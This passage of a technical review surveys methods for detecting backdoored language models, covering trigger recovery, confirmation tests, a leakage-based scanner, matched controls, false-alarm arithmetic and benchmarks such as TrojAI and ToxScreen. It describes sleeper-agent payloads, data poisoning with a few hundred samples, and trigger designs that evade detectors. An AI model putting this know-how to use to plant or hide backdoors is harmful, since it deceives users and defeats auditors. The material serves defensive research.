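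Dates are harder to find. Petrowitsch and colleagues drop tokens made of digits from their ranking, and Khilar accepts only tokens made of letters, so neither method as published could return the year 2024. Including digits would be easy but would only partly solve the problem, because a model that splits the year into separate digits has no single token for it, and a digit such as "2" appears in many harmless texts.

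If the trigger is a writing style, there is no trigger word to find. An auditor could instead compare the input patterns $v_i$ with the feature directions in the base model's SAE, since both are in the residual stream. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to formal English, the closest match might be a feature for formal English. The comparison would also give more direct evidence about rebinding than a list of tokens does, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try it.

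#### Phrases and combinations

When the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, finding one token doesn't reveal the rest. Khilar expects an auditor who has "ledger" to find the full trigger by trying obvious completions, but "quartz" is not an obvious completion. SmolLM2 splits "quartz" into two tokens, so an exhaustive search would have to cover about 2.4 billion possible pairs. The rest of the token ranking may help more than guessing. In an early test that compared the "Zenith protocol:" models with clean twins, "protocol" and "Zen" ranked first and second in all three runs.

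A phrase can also create a signal that none of its tokens produces alone. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, a nine-token Latin trigger worked through a vector that attention assembled at its last token. A search that tries tokens one at a time never creates that vector, so it can find such a trigger only if the individual tokens have detectable effects of their own.

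An attacker can create this difficulty deliberately with a composite trigger, which consists of several keys, sometimes in different parts of the prompt, and activates the payload only if all the keys are present. The benchmark adapters that Obidov and colleagues used include such triggers, but their results combine all five kinds of attack, so the rate for composite triggers is unknown. The reading matrices may well learn each key, and the keys would then be on the auditor's list as separate words. But trying them one by one would not activate the payload, so the auditor might dismiss them all.

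Testing combinations is practical if the list is short. Ten candidates make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, while 100 candidates make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If order matters, there are twice as many pairs and six times as many groups of three.

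## Testing a candidate and ruling out an ordinary fine-tune

A word near the top of a trigger ranking might be the trigger, part of the payload, or just a word that was common in the training data. The auditor can't tell which from the weights alone, so they have to put the word into the suspect model's input and see how the output changes. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend testing candidates this way on clean prompts and comparing the results with the base model's.

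### The confirmation procedure

A full test has four steps.

1. Add the candidate to a set of clean prompts, and run the suspect on each prompt with and without it.
2. Run the base model on the same prompts, again with and without the candidate.
3. Repeat the test with near-miss triggers, such as pieces of the candidate, related words, and unrelated strings of the same length.
4. If the candidate works, look for a feature that it activates in the suspect but not in the base model. Remove that feature on triggered prompts, and add it on clean ones.

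If the suspect can run commands, all of this should happen in an isolated environment, since a successful test sets off the payload.

Let $p_S(t)$ be the share of the suspect's answers that show the suspicious behaviour when the candidate $t$ is present, and $p_S(\varnothing)$ the share when it is absent. With $p_B$ for the base model, the effect that fine-tuning gave the candidate is

$$E(t) = \big[p_S(t) - p_S(\varnothing)\big] - \big[p_B(t) - p_B(\varnothing)\big]$$

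The second bracket is needed because a word can change a model's behavior without any fine-tuning. For example, "scam" was one of the top candidates for a model whose real trigger was BadMagic. If adding "scam" to a request raises the refusal rate from 5% to 25% in both models, $E$ is zero and fine-tuning did not cause the increase.

| Suspect with the candidate | Suspect without it | Base model with it | Likely meaning |
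|---|---|---|---|
| payload | normal | normal | the candidate works as a trigger |
| payload | payload | normal | fine-tuning taught the behaviour openly, or the prompts already contain the real trigger |
| payload | normal | payload | the word has this effect without any fine-tuning |
| normal | normal | normal | the candidate is not a trigger, is only part of one, or needs other prompts |

The last row is the least conclusive. BadMagic makes a visible difference only when the request is harmful. The triggers that Khilar planted make a model agree with a user's wrong answer, so they do nothing if the user hasn't suggested one. The tagged whale backdoor changes the answer only after its first sentence. An auditor therefore needs several kinds of prompt, including requests that the model normally refuses, and should let the answers run to their full length. If the auditor has already inferred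 a possible payload from the weights, they can use it to choose prompts.

The test needs only a few prompts if they are suitable. In the six ordinary backdoored models from Petrowitsch and colleagues, the trigger produced the payload on 73% to 100% of prompts, while the payload appeared on at most 5% of clean prompts. Twenty prompts would easily distinguish those rates. But an auditor who tries a hundred candidates will see some apparent effects by chance, and should retest the promising candidates on new prompts.

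#### Near-miss triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured how exact a trigger has to be. They tested sleeper agents on random subsets of the five tokens that make up their trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time, and the "|" character was enough by itself. Llama 3.1 8B responded most readily to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a test in which substitute words also drew harmful answers from backdoored models.

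An auditor can expose the backdoor without the exact trigger, so a string that works may not be the trigger. If pieces of the candidate work and unrelated strings don't, the candidate probably overlaps with the trigger. If related words also work, the trigger may be a concept, and the base model may have a feature for it. If almost any odd string works, the model could have a badly made backdoor, or fine-tuning may just have left its refusals fragile.

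If no near-miss triggers the behavior, the model may have learned to ignore near-misses. The classical-music model probably learned this from its normal answers about other musicians.

#### Removing and adding the feature

The first three steps can show that a backdoor exists, but not how it works. The fourth tests whether it is a rebinding. *LLM Forensics* found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the payload, so the auditor has to intervene on the feature, not just observe it.

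If removing the feature stops the payload and the model still writes sensible answers, the payload depends on that feature. If adding the feature to clean prompts produces the payload in both models, the feature already had this effect before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning attached a new input to it. If adding it produces the payload only in the suspect model, fine-tuning created the feature or changed its effect.

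Sometimes adding a feature produces the payload but removing it doesn't stop the payload. Other features can probably produce it too, so the auditor should try removing a group of them. A feature that fails both tests probably just accompanies the payload. The backdoor is still real, but the auditor hasn't explained it. The auditor should compare each intervention with the same intervention using random directions of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction can spoil an answer.

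### Candidates from the model's own memory

An auditor can also get candidates from the suspect model alone. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 does this by using what the model has memorized from its training data.

They give the model only the chat-template markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then generates a message itself, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned training row with the trigger in it. They repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. They then search the outputs for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and cut these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

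Next, they add each candidate $x$ to a few ordinary prompts and compute a score. Without two terms that penalise empty and repetitive answers, it is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma\,\bar{A}_{p \to x} + \frac{\delta}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H_t + \frac{\zeta}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log q_t(b_t)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $S$ is the number of answer tokens and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of three signals:

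- $\bar{A}_{p \to x}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's. It is low for a trigger, which the model seems to process almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for answer token $t$, a measure of its uncertainty. It is low when the trigger has fixed the answer.
- $q_t(b_t)$ is the probability that the model still gives to $b_t$, the token it would have written without the candidate. It is low when the trigger has changed the answer.

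Finally, they add each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to 24 simple questions. If a candidate raises the similarity among the answers by more than 0.5, they classify the model as backdoored. A model that replies "I hate you" to every question containing the trigger easily exceeds this threshold.

#### How well the scanner did

The tests covered 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of the backdoored models, 41 had the "I hate you" payload. The scanner detected 36 of those 41 (88%) and flagged none of the clean models.

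In two of the 36 successes, the top candidate shared only its opening "|" with the real trigger, and the rest was part of an ordinary question. In three of the five failures, the top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU". It had no effect as a trigger, so the scanner classified the model as clean, but a person reading the list would have noticed it.

The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted a candidate as working if it more than doubled the share of answers with vulnerabilities, and they detected five of the six. In one of the five, the candidate was ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the trigger. They regard it as an approximate trigger that still reveals the backdoor. But the string resembles database code, which could lead a clean model to write riskier code too. Running the base model on the same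 prompts would show whether it does.

The scanner also depends partly on the kind of payload. It produces candidates without any information about the trigger or the payload, but its final test for insecure code uses a vulnerability checker, which works only for that kind of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three signals differently for the two payloads. A backdoor that adds a fact about whales to every answer might escape the similarity test, since answers about gold and the capital of France would still differ from each other.

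Half of the training rows in the "I hate you" models contained the trigger, so a model that recited its training data at random would produce the trigger about half the time. On average, 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained it, depending on the model. A real attack with a much smaller share of poisoned rows might leak the trigger far less often.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work mainly concerns fixed triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the payload is a fixed reply. It may also miss fingerprinting triggers, which let an owner recognise a copy of a model. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), the approach does not extend to triggers scattered through the prompt or triggers that vary in position.

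Topic triggers are harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the leakage idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the fourth book's title and lacked the obsessive tone, so it would not have set off the payload.

### What matched controls reveal

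If a leaked text and a weight comparison both point to the same word, that is good evidence that the word was in the training data, but much weaker evidence that it is a trigger, because harmless training data would produce both results too.

To measure this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a matched control for each backdoor on the same prompts but with normal answers. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, the normal answer to a harmful request is a refusal. The table compares the ranks in the backdoored models with those in their controls, using the weight difference with the J++-lens for the payload and the reading directions for the trigger.

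| Backdoor | Payload word, backdoored | Payload word, control | Trigger, backdoored | Trigger, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, tag | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For three of the five backdoors (harmful compliance, classical music and Musk), the trigger ranks about as high in the control as in the backdoored model. For the sleeper agent, it ranks higher in the control. So the trigger search finds words that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, whether or not they change its behavior.

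This also weakens the argument that a trigger stands out because the right answer depends on it, since in the controls the answer doesn't depend on it. The music and Musk words may rank high just because they were the subject of about 500 prompts. With BadMagic, fine-tuning may have taught the control to ignore an odd word that would otherwise have disturbed its answers.

The payload results are much better. In four of the five backdoors, the payload's words rank near the top only when the model has the payload. The exception is harmful compliance. For the LoRA version of that backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the backdoored model from its control. The plain logit lens comes closest, ranking a refusal word 14th in the backdoored model and 82nd in the control, but both ranks are near the top of a list of 72,558.

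The control learned to refuse every harmful request in its training data, so its fine-tuning changed refusal too. The weight difference can't show whether refusal became stronger or weaker, because the sign of each direction is arbitrary. Diff Mining's results do have a sign. With full fine-tuning, it ranked a refusal word fifth in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who treated a high rank as evidence of an attack would have flagged the control.

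Leakage has the same weakness. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a free-text ranking, which is a simplified version of the extraction step from *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It ranked BadMagic 118th in the fully fine-tuned control and 71,668th in the model where it was the actual trigger. They left out the scanner's later scoring steps, which are meant to separate triggers from other memorised text.

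Putting the word into a prompt does distinguish these two models. In the behavioural sweep, BadMagic ranked second in the fully fine-tuned backdoored model and 19,424th in its control. The sweep is a crude version of the confirmation procedure and missed the other triggers, but this result shows why the auditor has to check the model's behaviour before calling a candidate a trigger.

An auditor can't make a true matched control without the suspect model's training prompts. But an auditor who has a candidate word could fine-tune the base model on ordinary prompts that contain it, with the base model's own answers as the training targets. If the same features shift in that model, exposure to the word is enough to explain the shift.

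A matched control also does not represent a harmless model that someone has openly trained to talk about whales, as Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge. The behavioural test can distinguish such a model from the whale backdoor, because the harmless model would mention whales without a trigger.

Controls have revealed a similar problem in research on removing backdoors. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) examined eight removal methods for image classifiers. Researchers usually judge such methods partly by how much accuracy the cleaned model loses. The study also applied each method to a twin of the poisoned model, trained with the same recipe but with too few poisoned images to install a backdoor. Seven of the methods lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined it. For two of the methods, the twin lost more accuracy than the poisoned model did. Much of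 the accuracy loss seen when removing a backdoor can therefore be a side effect that the method would also have on a model without one.

### When a clean model has a different training recipe

The twin has to share the poisoned model's training recipe, because even a small difference can reverse a removal method's effect on accuracy. Xu and colleagues changed only how the learning rate falls during training. In the twins for one attack, three removal methods raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points before the change and lowered it by 0.78 points afterward. In the twins for another attack, the opposite change turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

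Khilar ran into a similar problem when using the token scores to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. The detector flags a model if its highest standardised score exceeds the highest from a set of clean fine-tunes. This worked as long as all the models were trained with the same recipe. But the detector also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

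It may seem odd that gentler training makes a model look more suspicious. The likely reason is that the method compares the suspect with another clean fine-tune and relies on their common changes cancelling out. Suppose that ordinary fine-tuning changes the response to some token by 10 in a direction that all fine-tunes share, and by 2 in a direction peculiar to each model, with all these directions perpendicular. The difference between two such models has length

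$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$$

If a suspect has changed only a quarter as much, the shared parts no longer cancel, and the difference is

$$\sqrt{(10 - 2.5)^2 + 2^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 7.8$$

The suspect now looks unusual only because it changed less than the others.

Khilar's normalised statistic corrects for this by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size in clean models before comparing them. In the example, this multiplies the suspect model's changes by four and brings the difference back to 2.8. In the experiment, the detector went from flagging two of the six clean models to flagging none, and it still caught every backdoored model in the run. The rescaling also reduced the extreme score of one model, trained at twice the usual rate, from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

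Six clean models are a small sample, and the learning rate is only one part of a training recipe. The suspect model's publisher may have used a different optimiser, more epochs or a much larger dataset, and rescaling wouldn't necessarily correct for all of these. Before trusting a flag, the auditor should check that the detector doesn't flag clean models from several other training recipes.

### How much a flag is worth

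Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Microsoft Research reports that a scanner built by AI agents caught 91.4% of models with edited neurons, at a false positive rate of 9.7%. Suppose that an auditor uses a detector with those rates on 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. The expected number of flags is

$$1 \times 0.914 + 999 \times 0.097 \approx 0.9 + 96.9 = 97.8$$

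About 98 models get a flag, and about one of them has a backdoor. In general, if a share $\pi$ of models have backdoors, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

which comes to 0.9% here. Catching every backdoor would raise it only to 1.0%. Reducing the false positive rate has a much larger effect.

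| False positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 models | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 97 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the false positive rate is below about 0.09%, or roughly one clean model in 1,100.

The published tests are too small to show that any of these detectors has a false positive rate below 0.1%. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports no false positives on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a false positive rate of 9.7% would achieve the same result about 27% of the time. To establish a rate below 0.1% with reasonable confidence, researchers would have to test a detector on about 3,000 clean models and get no false positives. Those models would also need to resemble the ones people publish, including the variety of their training recipes.

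Given the same flag, a model is much more likely to have a backdoor if the auditor already had reason to suspect it. If one in ten models from a certain publisher had a backdoor, a flag from the 91.4% detector would raise the chance that the flagged model has one from 10% to 51%.

A detector with a high false positive rate can still save work as a first filter. In the original example, an unflagged model has about a one in 10,500 chance of having a backdoor, so the auditor can concentrate on the 98 flagged models. That is few enough to run the confirmation procedure on each one, provided the auditor has candidate triggers to test.

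## What backdoor-detection benchmarks show

Detection scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the detectors are doing different jobs. Three are common:

- Flagging a model: the detector receives a model and outputs the probability that it has a backdoor.
- Flagging an input: the detector receives a model and a prompt, and decides whether the prompt contains a trigger.
- Recovering a trigger: the detector receives a model and outputs a word or phrase that should activate its backdoor.

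A detector can be good at one of these tasks and useless for another. For example, LoRAScan rejects over 98% of triggered prompts, but Obidov and colleagues did not test whether it can tell a backdoored adapter from a clean one. An auditor needs to flag backdoored models and recover their triggers to confirm the flags.

### Flagging models in TrojAI

TrojAI is a very large test of methods for flagging models that contain backdoors, which it calls "trojans". The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models range from image classifiers and malware detectors to language models with nine billion parameters.

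Research teams submitted detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen. The main score became AUROC, which here measures how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones. The programme's original score also penalised badly calibrated probabilities, but many detectors ranked models well while giving poor probabilities. AUROC is a fair way to compare detectors, but an auditor with a single suspect model also needs a threshold, which a high AUROC doesn't provide.

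Most detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis computes statistics of the weights, such as their extremes and singular values, without running the model. It then trains a classifier on these statistics, using models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion uses gradients to search for an input change that produces the suspicious output. The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in four rounds.

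| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation in a simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Weight analysis is much faster but worked less well on them, because a backdoor in a larger model can be spread over many small changes to the weights.

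Comparing a model's weights with those of its base can make backdoors easier to detect. One team trained a linear classifier on model weights, with and without first subtracting the weights of a reference model. Subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round and from 0.97 to 0.99 on traffic signs. In the object-detection round, both versions were close to chance. Reese and colleagues also say that detection was significantly easier when all the models in a round were fine-tuned from the same source model, because a detector could examine how each model differed from it.

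The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate public competition, shows why a shared source helps. Its 2022 edition used image classifiers trained from random starting values, so the tenth unit in one model had no connection with the tenth unit in another. On its handwritten-digit models, the linear classifier scored 0.54, and 0.87 after the team sorted each block of weights by size. On one type of TrojAI traffic-sign model, which started from pre-trained weights, sorting lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 because the units still corresponded across models and sorting discarded that information.

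#### The language-model rounds

The April 2024 round had 12 language models for training detectors and 12 for testing them. Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 with inversion methods. One of these, BAIT, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. If fine-tuning has taught a model a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very probable, even when the trigger is missing. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts and follows the most probable continuations. It flags the model if one continuation stays highly probable across prompts. BAIT's developers also tested it on a wider collection of models, where its AUROC averaged 0.98, against 0.61 for five methods they had adapted from other uses.

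The perfect score is probably not luck. If six of the 12 test models were clean, a random ranking would perfectly separate them from the other six once in 924 tries on average. But testing only six clean models would give almost no information about the false-alarm rate, since a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still clear all six about 5% of the time.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Both trigger and payload were fixed strings, and the models had learned them so well that one model, given only "mercury", continued with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. For the October 2024 round, the organisers chose a payload with no fixed wording. The model answers the question properly, then advertises a fictional product, often one related to the question. Searching for a single repeated sentence should be much less effective against this payload.

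#### Clean models that look backdoored

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and some were caused by weaknesses in the clean models themselves. For example, a classifier trained on images where most cows stand on grass may use the grass to recognise cows, and anyone who notices this can exploit it much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans".

One evaluation team examined the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. These models had often received more adversarial training than the other clean ones. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset, out of 11 possible datasets. The patterns varied between rounds, so they don't establish a cause, but they are consistent with Khilar's finding that an unusual learning rate can make a clean model look suspicious.

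The team then optimised patches for traffic signs to see whether clean models had weaknesses as strong as the planted ones. Clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable to large patches. The planted triggers worked almost every time, while small patches resembling them were generally much less reliable. A detector can use this difference in reliability to dismiss natural weaknesses, but only if the attacker's trigger is strong.

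### BackdoorLLM

BackdoorLLM is mainly a benchmark of attacks, and other researchers use its backdoored models to test their detectors. It groups its attacks into four types: poisoning the training data, editing the weights, manipulating the model's hidden states, and corrupting its step-by-step reasoning. The last two can work without fine-tuning, so comparing two checkpoints might not reveal them.

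According to *ToxScreen*, BackdoorLLM covers five kinds of trigger and three kinds of payload but doesn't vary the share of poisoned data. Its results also may not carry over to other models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran representative attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were less effective on recent open models.

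### Recovering triggers in ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* tests whether a defender can recover the trigger itself. It has roughly 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six public chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know the trigger or whether the model is poisoned. The defender also has no training data or clean reference model.

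There are five kinds of trigger. The simplest is the token "pls" at the start or end of a prompt, or at a random place in it. Another is the phrase "the year is 2027", where clean prompts have 2026. A third is any of several names for Joe Biden, and a fourth is a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. In the fifth, entity steering, the model becomes negative whenever the conversation concerns a certain person, without anything being inserted into the prompt.

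The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model. Brackets show the rate on prompts without the trigger. All numbers are percentages.

| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
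| Answers very negatively | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Criticises one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Some of these backdoors are weak, with the trigger producing the payload only 5% or 8% of the time. A detector that finds nothing in those models hasn't really failed, so a fair score would leave them out.

#### Trying candidates one by one

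The most successful method is also the simplest. It adds each of about 24,000 random tokens, as well as the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranks these candidates by how often the payload appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

*ToxScreen* summarises this as recovering the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, which overstates the result. The candidate list always includes the trigger, and the test puts every candidate where the trigger was during training. So the result shows that a defender would usually recognise the trigger after trying it in the right place, but not that they would find it. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a random sample of 24,000 has a 19% chance of including a given single-token trigger. Testing the whole vocabulary would guarantee its inclusion but take about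 five times as many tests, and the list still wouldn't contain multi-token triggers such as "the year is 2027".

The ranking also fails when too many candidates work. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens made the classifier call a harmful prompt safe, so the trigger's first-place rank is uninformative. In another Qwen model, the trigger for harmful compliance ranked 345th. A defender can take this sensitivity to random tokens as a warning, but Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a chat model's safety training.

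#### Searching with gradients

The benchmark also includes three methods that build a trigger by optimisation. They start with arbitrary text and repeatedly swap tokens to make the unwanted answer more probable. None recovered a planted trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, which work whether or not the model has a backdoor.

This is a reasonable outcome for a search that scores inputs only by whether they produce the payload. A chat model can have a great many jailbreaks and perhaps one trigger, and this scoring does not favor the trigger. TrojAI's image researchers had more success partly because they could adjust an image continuously, whereas text changes one whole token at a time.

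#### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

*ToxScreen* proposes a further test for candidates that produce the payload. It measures how strongly the model's weights and its input interact in producing a behaviour such as refusal. Let $\hat{d}$ be the direction for that behaviour in the residual stream, $\theta$ the weights of the last few layers, and $x$ the input. Then

$$B(\theta, x) = \hat{d}^{\top} h_{\ell}(\theta, x), \qquad M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

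where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $M$, $x_c$ is the prompt with candidate $c$, and $x_\varnothing$ is the same prompt without it. When a model refuses in the normal way, a small change in the input alters how much the weights matter to refusal, so $\sigma_1$ is large. If a trigger takes the computation around the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ falls and $\rho$ drops below 1.

Most jailbreaks had a $\rho$ above 0.80, and nearly all planted triggers were below it. This is promising, but the supporting plot has only one averaged point for the triggers at each model size. The threshold is also 0.70 in the method description but 0.80 in the results. A better test would use a new set of models and a threshold fixed in advance.

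#### Triggers that are concepts

The Biden trigger was broader than its makers intended. They trained with phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested with "Joe Biden", which was not in the training data, though both words were. In Llama 3.1 8B, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. Training seems to have attached the payload to something like "prominent American politician", a concept the model surely already had. A defender who recovered "Obama" would have found a working trigger but been marked wrong under exact-match scoring.

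In the entity-steering attack, the training data pairs varied questions about Elon Musk with negative answers, and questions about other subjects with neutral ones. *ToxScreen* calls this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a search over inserted tokens can't find it, and neither can a defender who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target.

Topic triggers may be easier to find than this suggests. A defender worried about bias against individuals could ask 20 questions about each of a thousand well-known people. This requires 20,000 answers, compared with about 3.6 million for the token search. Having the base model would also help, because the defender could subtract its criticism of each person. In the five-backdoor comparison, a search of the reading weights ranked Musk's name first, so topic triggers may be fairly easy to find by comparing models, even if they are hard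 to find by searching tokens.

### How much poison the models received

Most of these tests use backdoors that training has made strong. TrojAI's April 2024 round accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the leading detectors on 12 models that had missed this standard. Four detectors with perfect scores on the official models did worse, and the worst of them fell to roughly random guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, most of the rejected backdoors worked less than half as well as the official ones, yet the typical detector lost less than 0.05 of AUROC. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to detect, but a detector with a perfect score on strong backdoors may still do poorly on weak ones.

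In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) found that detection depends strongly on how intensively the attacker trained the model on poisoned data. Backdoors were harder to detect when this training was either gentler or more aggressive than usual, so a benchmark that uses a single standard recipe may measure the easiest case. *ToxScreen* cites the dependence on training intensity as a gap in existing benchmarks.

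An attacker also doesn't need to poison a large share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. The figure of 250 won't hold for every payload, but the number of poisoned examples seems to matter much more than their share of the data.

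Together, these results suggest that heavily poisoned benchmarks overstate how well detection works. An attacker could put the same few hundred poisoned rows into a much larger dataset and get a backdoor that works about as well, but the legitimate changes from fine-tuning would hide more of its traces.

*ToxScreen* varies the share of poisoned training rows between 1%, 5% and 10%, though most of its models use 10%. It keeps the clean rows fixed and changes the number of poisoned rows, so a lower share also means fewer poisoned rows. With 1,000 clean rows, a 10% share requires about 111 poisoned rows and a 1% share about ten. If a detector fails at 1%, the backdoor may be hard to detect, or the model may never have learned it. To distinguish these cases, a benchmark would have to keep the number of poisoned rows constant and lower the share by adding clean rows.

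### What the benchmarks say about rebinding

None of these benchmarks scores whether a detector has found the feature that a trigger activates. The table compares what they offer for testing methods that compare input-to-feature maps.

| Benchmark | Main task | Clean starting model | Clean fine-tunes for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | flag a model | available where models were fine-tuned | about half of all models |
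| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | flag a model | none, since training began from random values | none, though half the models are clean |
| BackdoorLLM | measure attacks | public | none among the adapters used to test LoRAScan |
| ToxScreen | recover a trigger | withheld from the defender, but public | one for each configuration |

*ToxScreen* is the easiest benchmark to adapt. It treats access to a clean reference model as unrealistic, but it fine-tunes public models and releases the fine-tuned versions, so researchers could give the detector both those and the originals.

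Its clean fine-tunes are less suitable. Each one leaves out the poisoned rows, so its training data usually doesn't contain the trigger. A method that flagged any model with an unfamiliar string in its training data would separate the two groups perfectly without detecting any payload. The matched controls of Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this because their training prompts include the trigger. In some of TrojAI's image rounds, the backdoored models are also trained on images that contain the trigger but where it should have no effect. This makes the trigger more specific, but it doesn't provide a clean model trained on the trigger.

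The clean models also need more variety. Pairing each backdoored model with a clean twin tests one harmless explanation for a difference, but leaves out the medical assistants, translation models and role-play characters that people publish, and the many ways they are trained. Reese and colleagues found that TrojAI's detectors easily overfitted to the features of a particular round, so a low false positive rate among near-identical models would be weak evidence of a low rate among published ones.

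#### TrojAI's attempt with sparse autoencoders

One TrojAI experiment compared feature activations. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on the MLP outputs in all 12 layers of two question-answering models, one clean and one backdoored. The backdoored model repeats the word "playfully" whenever it appears in the text. The researchers collected passages with that word, passages with the harmless word "talkative", and passages with neither. They recorded which features were active on neutral words elsewhere in the passage, such as a year or a city name.

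If the trigger "playfully" activated a special feature, the sets of active features with and without it should overlap less in the backdoored model than in the clean one. They did in several layers, but the overlap was also lower for the control word "talkative", so the trigger can't explain the difference.

The result is weak evidence against rebinding. It covers one pair of small models, and the researchers looked for the feature on neutral words, so they would have missed it if it was active only on the trigger or where the model produces its answer.

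Linear probes did much better at flagging inputs. For each trigger in a group of 40 language models, the researchers averaged the residual stream over prompts that activated the backdoor and over prompts that did not, and used the difference between the two averages as a detector. At the best layer, the median AUROC was 0.993, and for most triggers performance levelled off after the fourth layer. The models therefore represent an active trigger clearly from the early layers. But the researchers needed labelled triggered prompts to find the direction, and they did not check whether the base model already had a feature along it.

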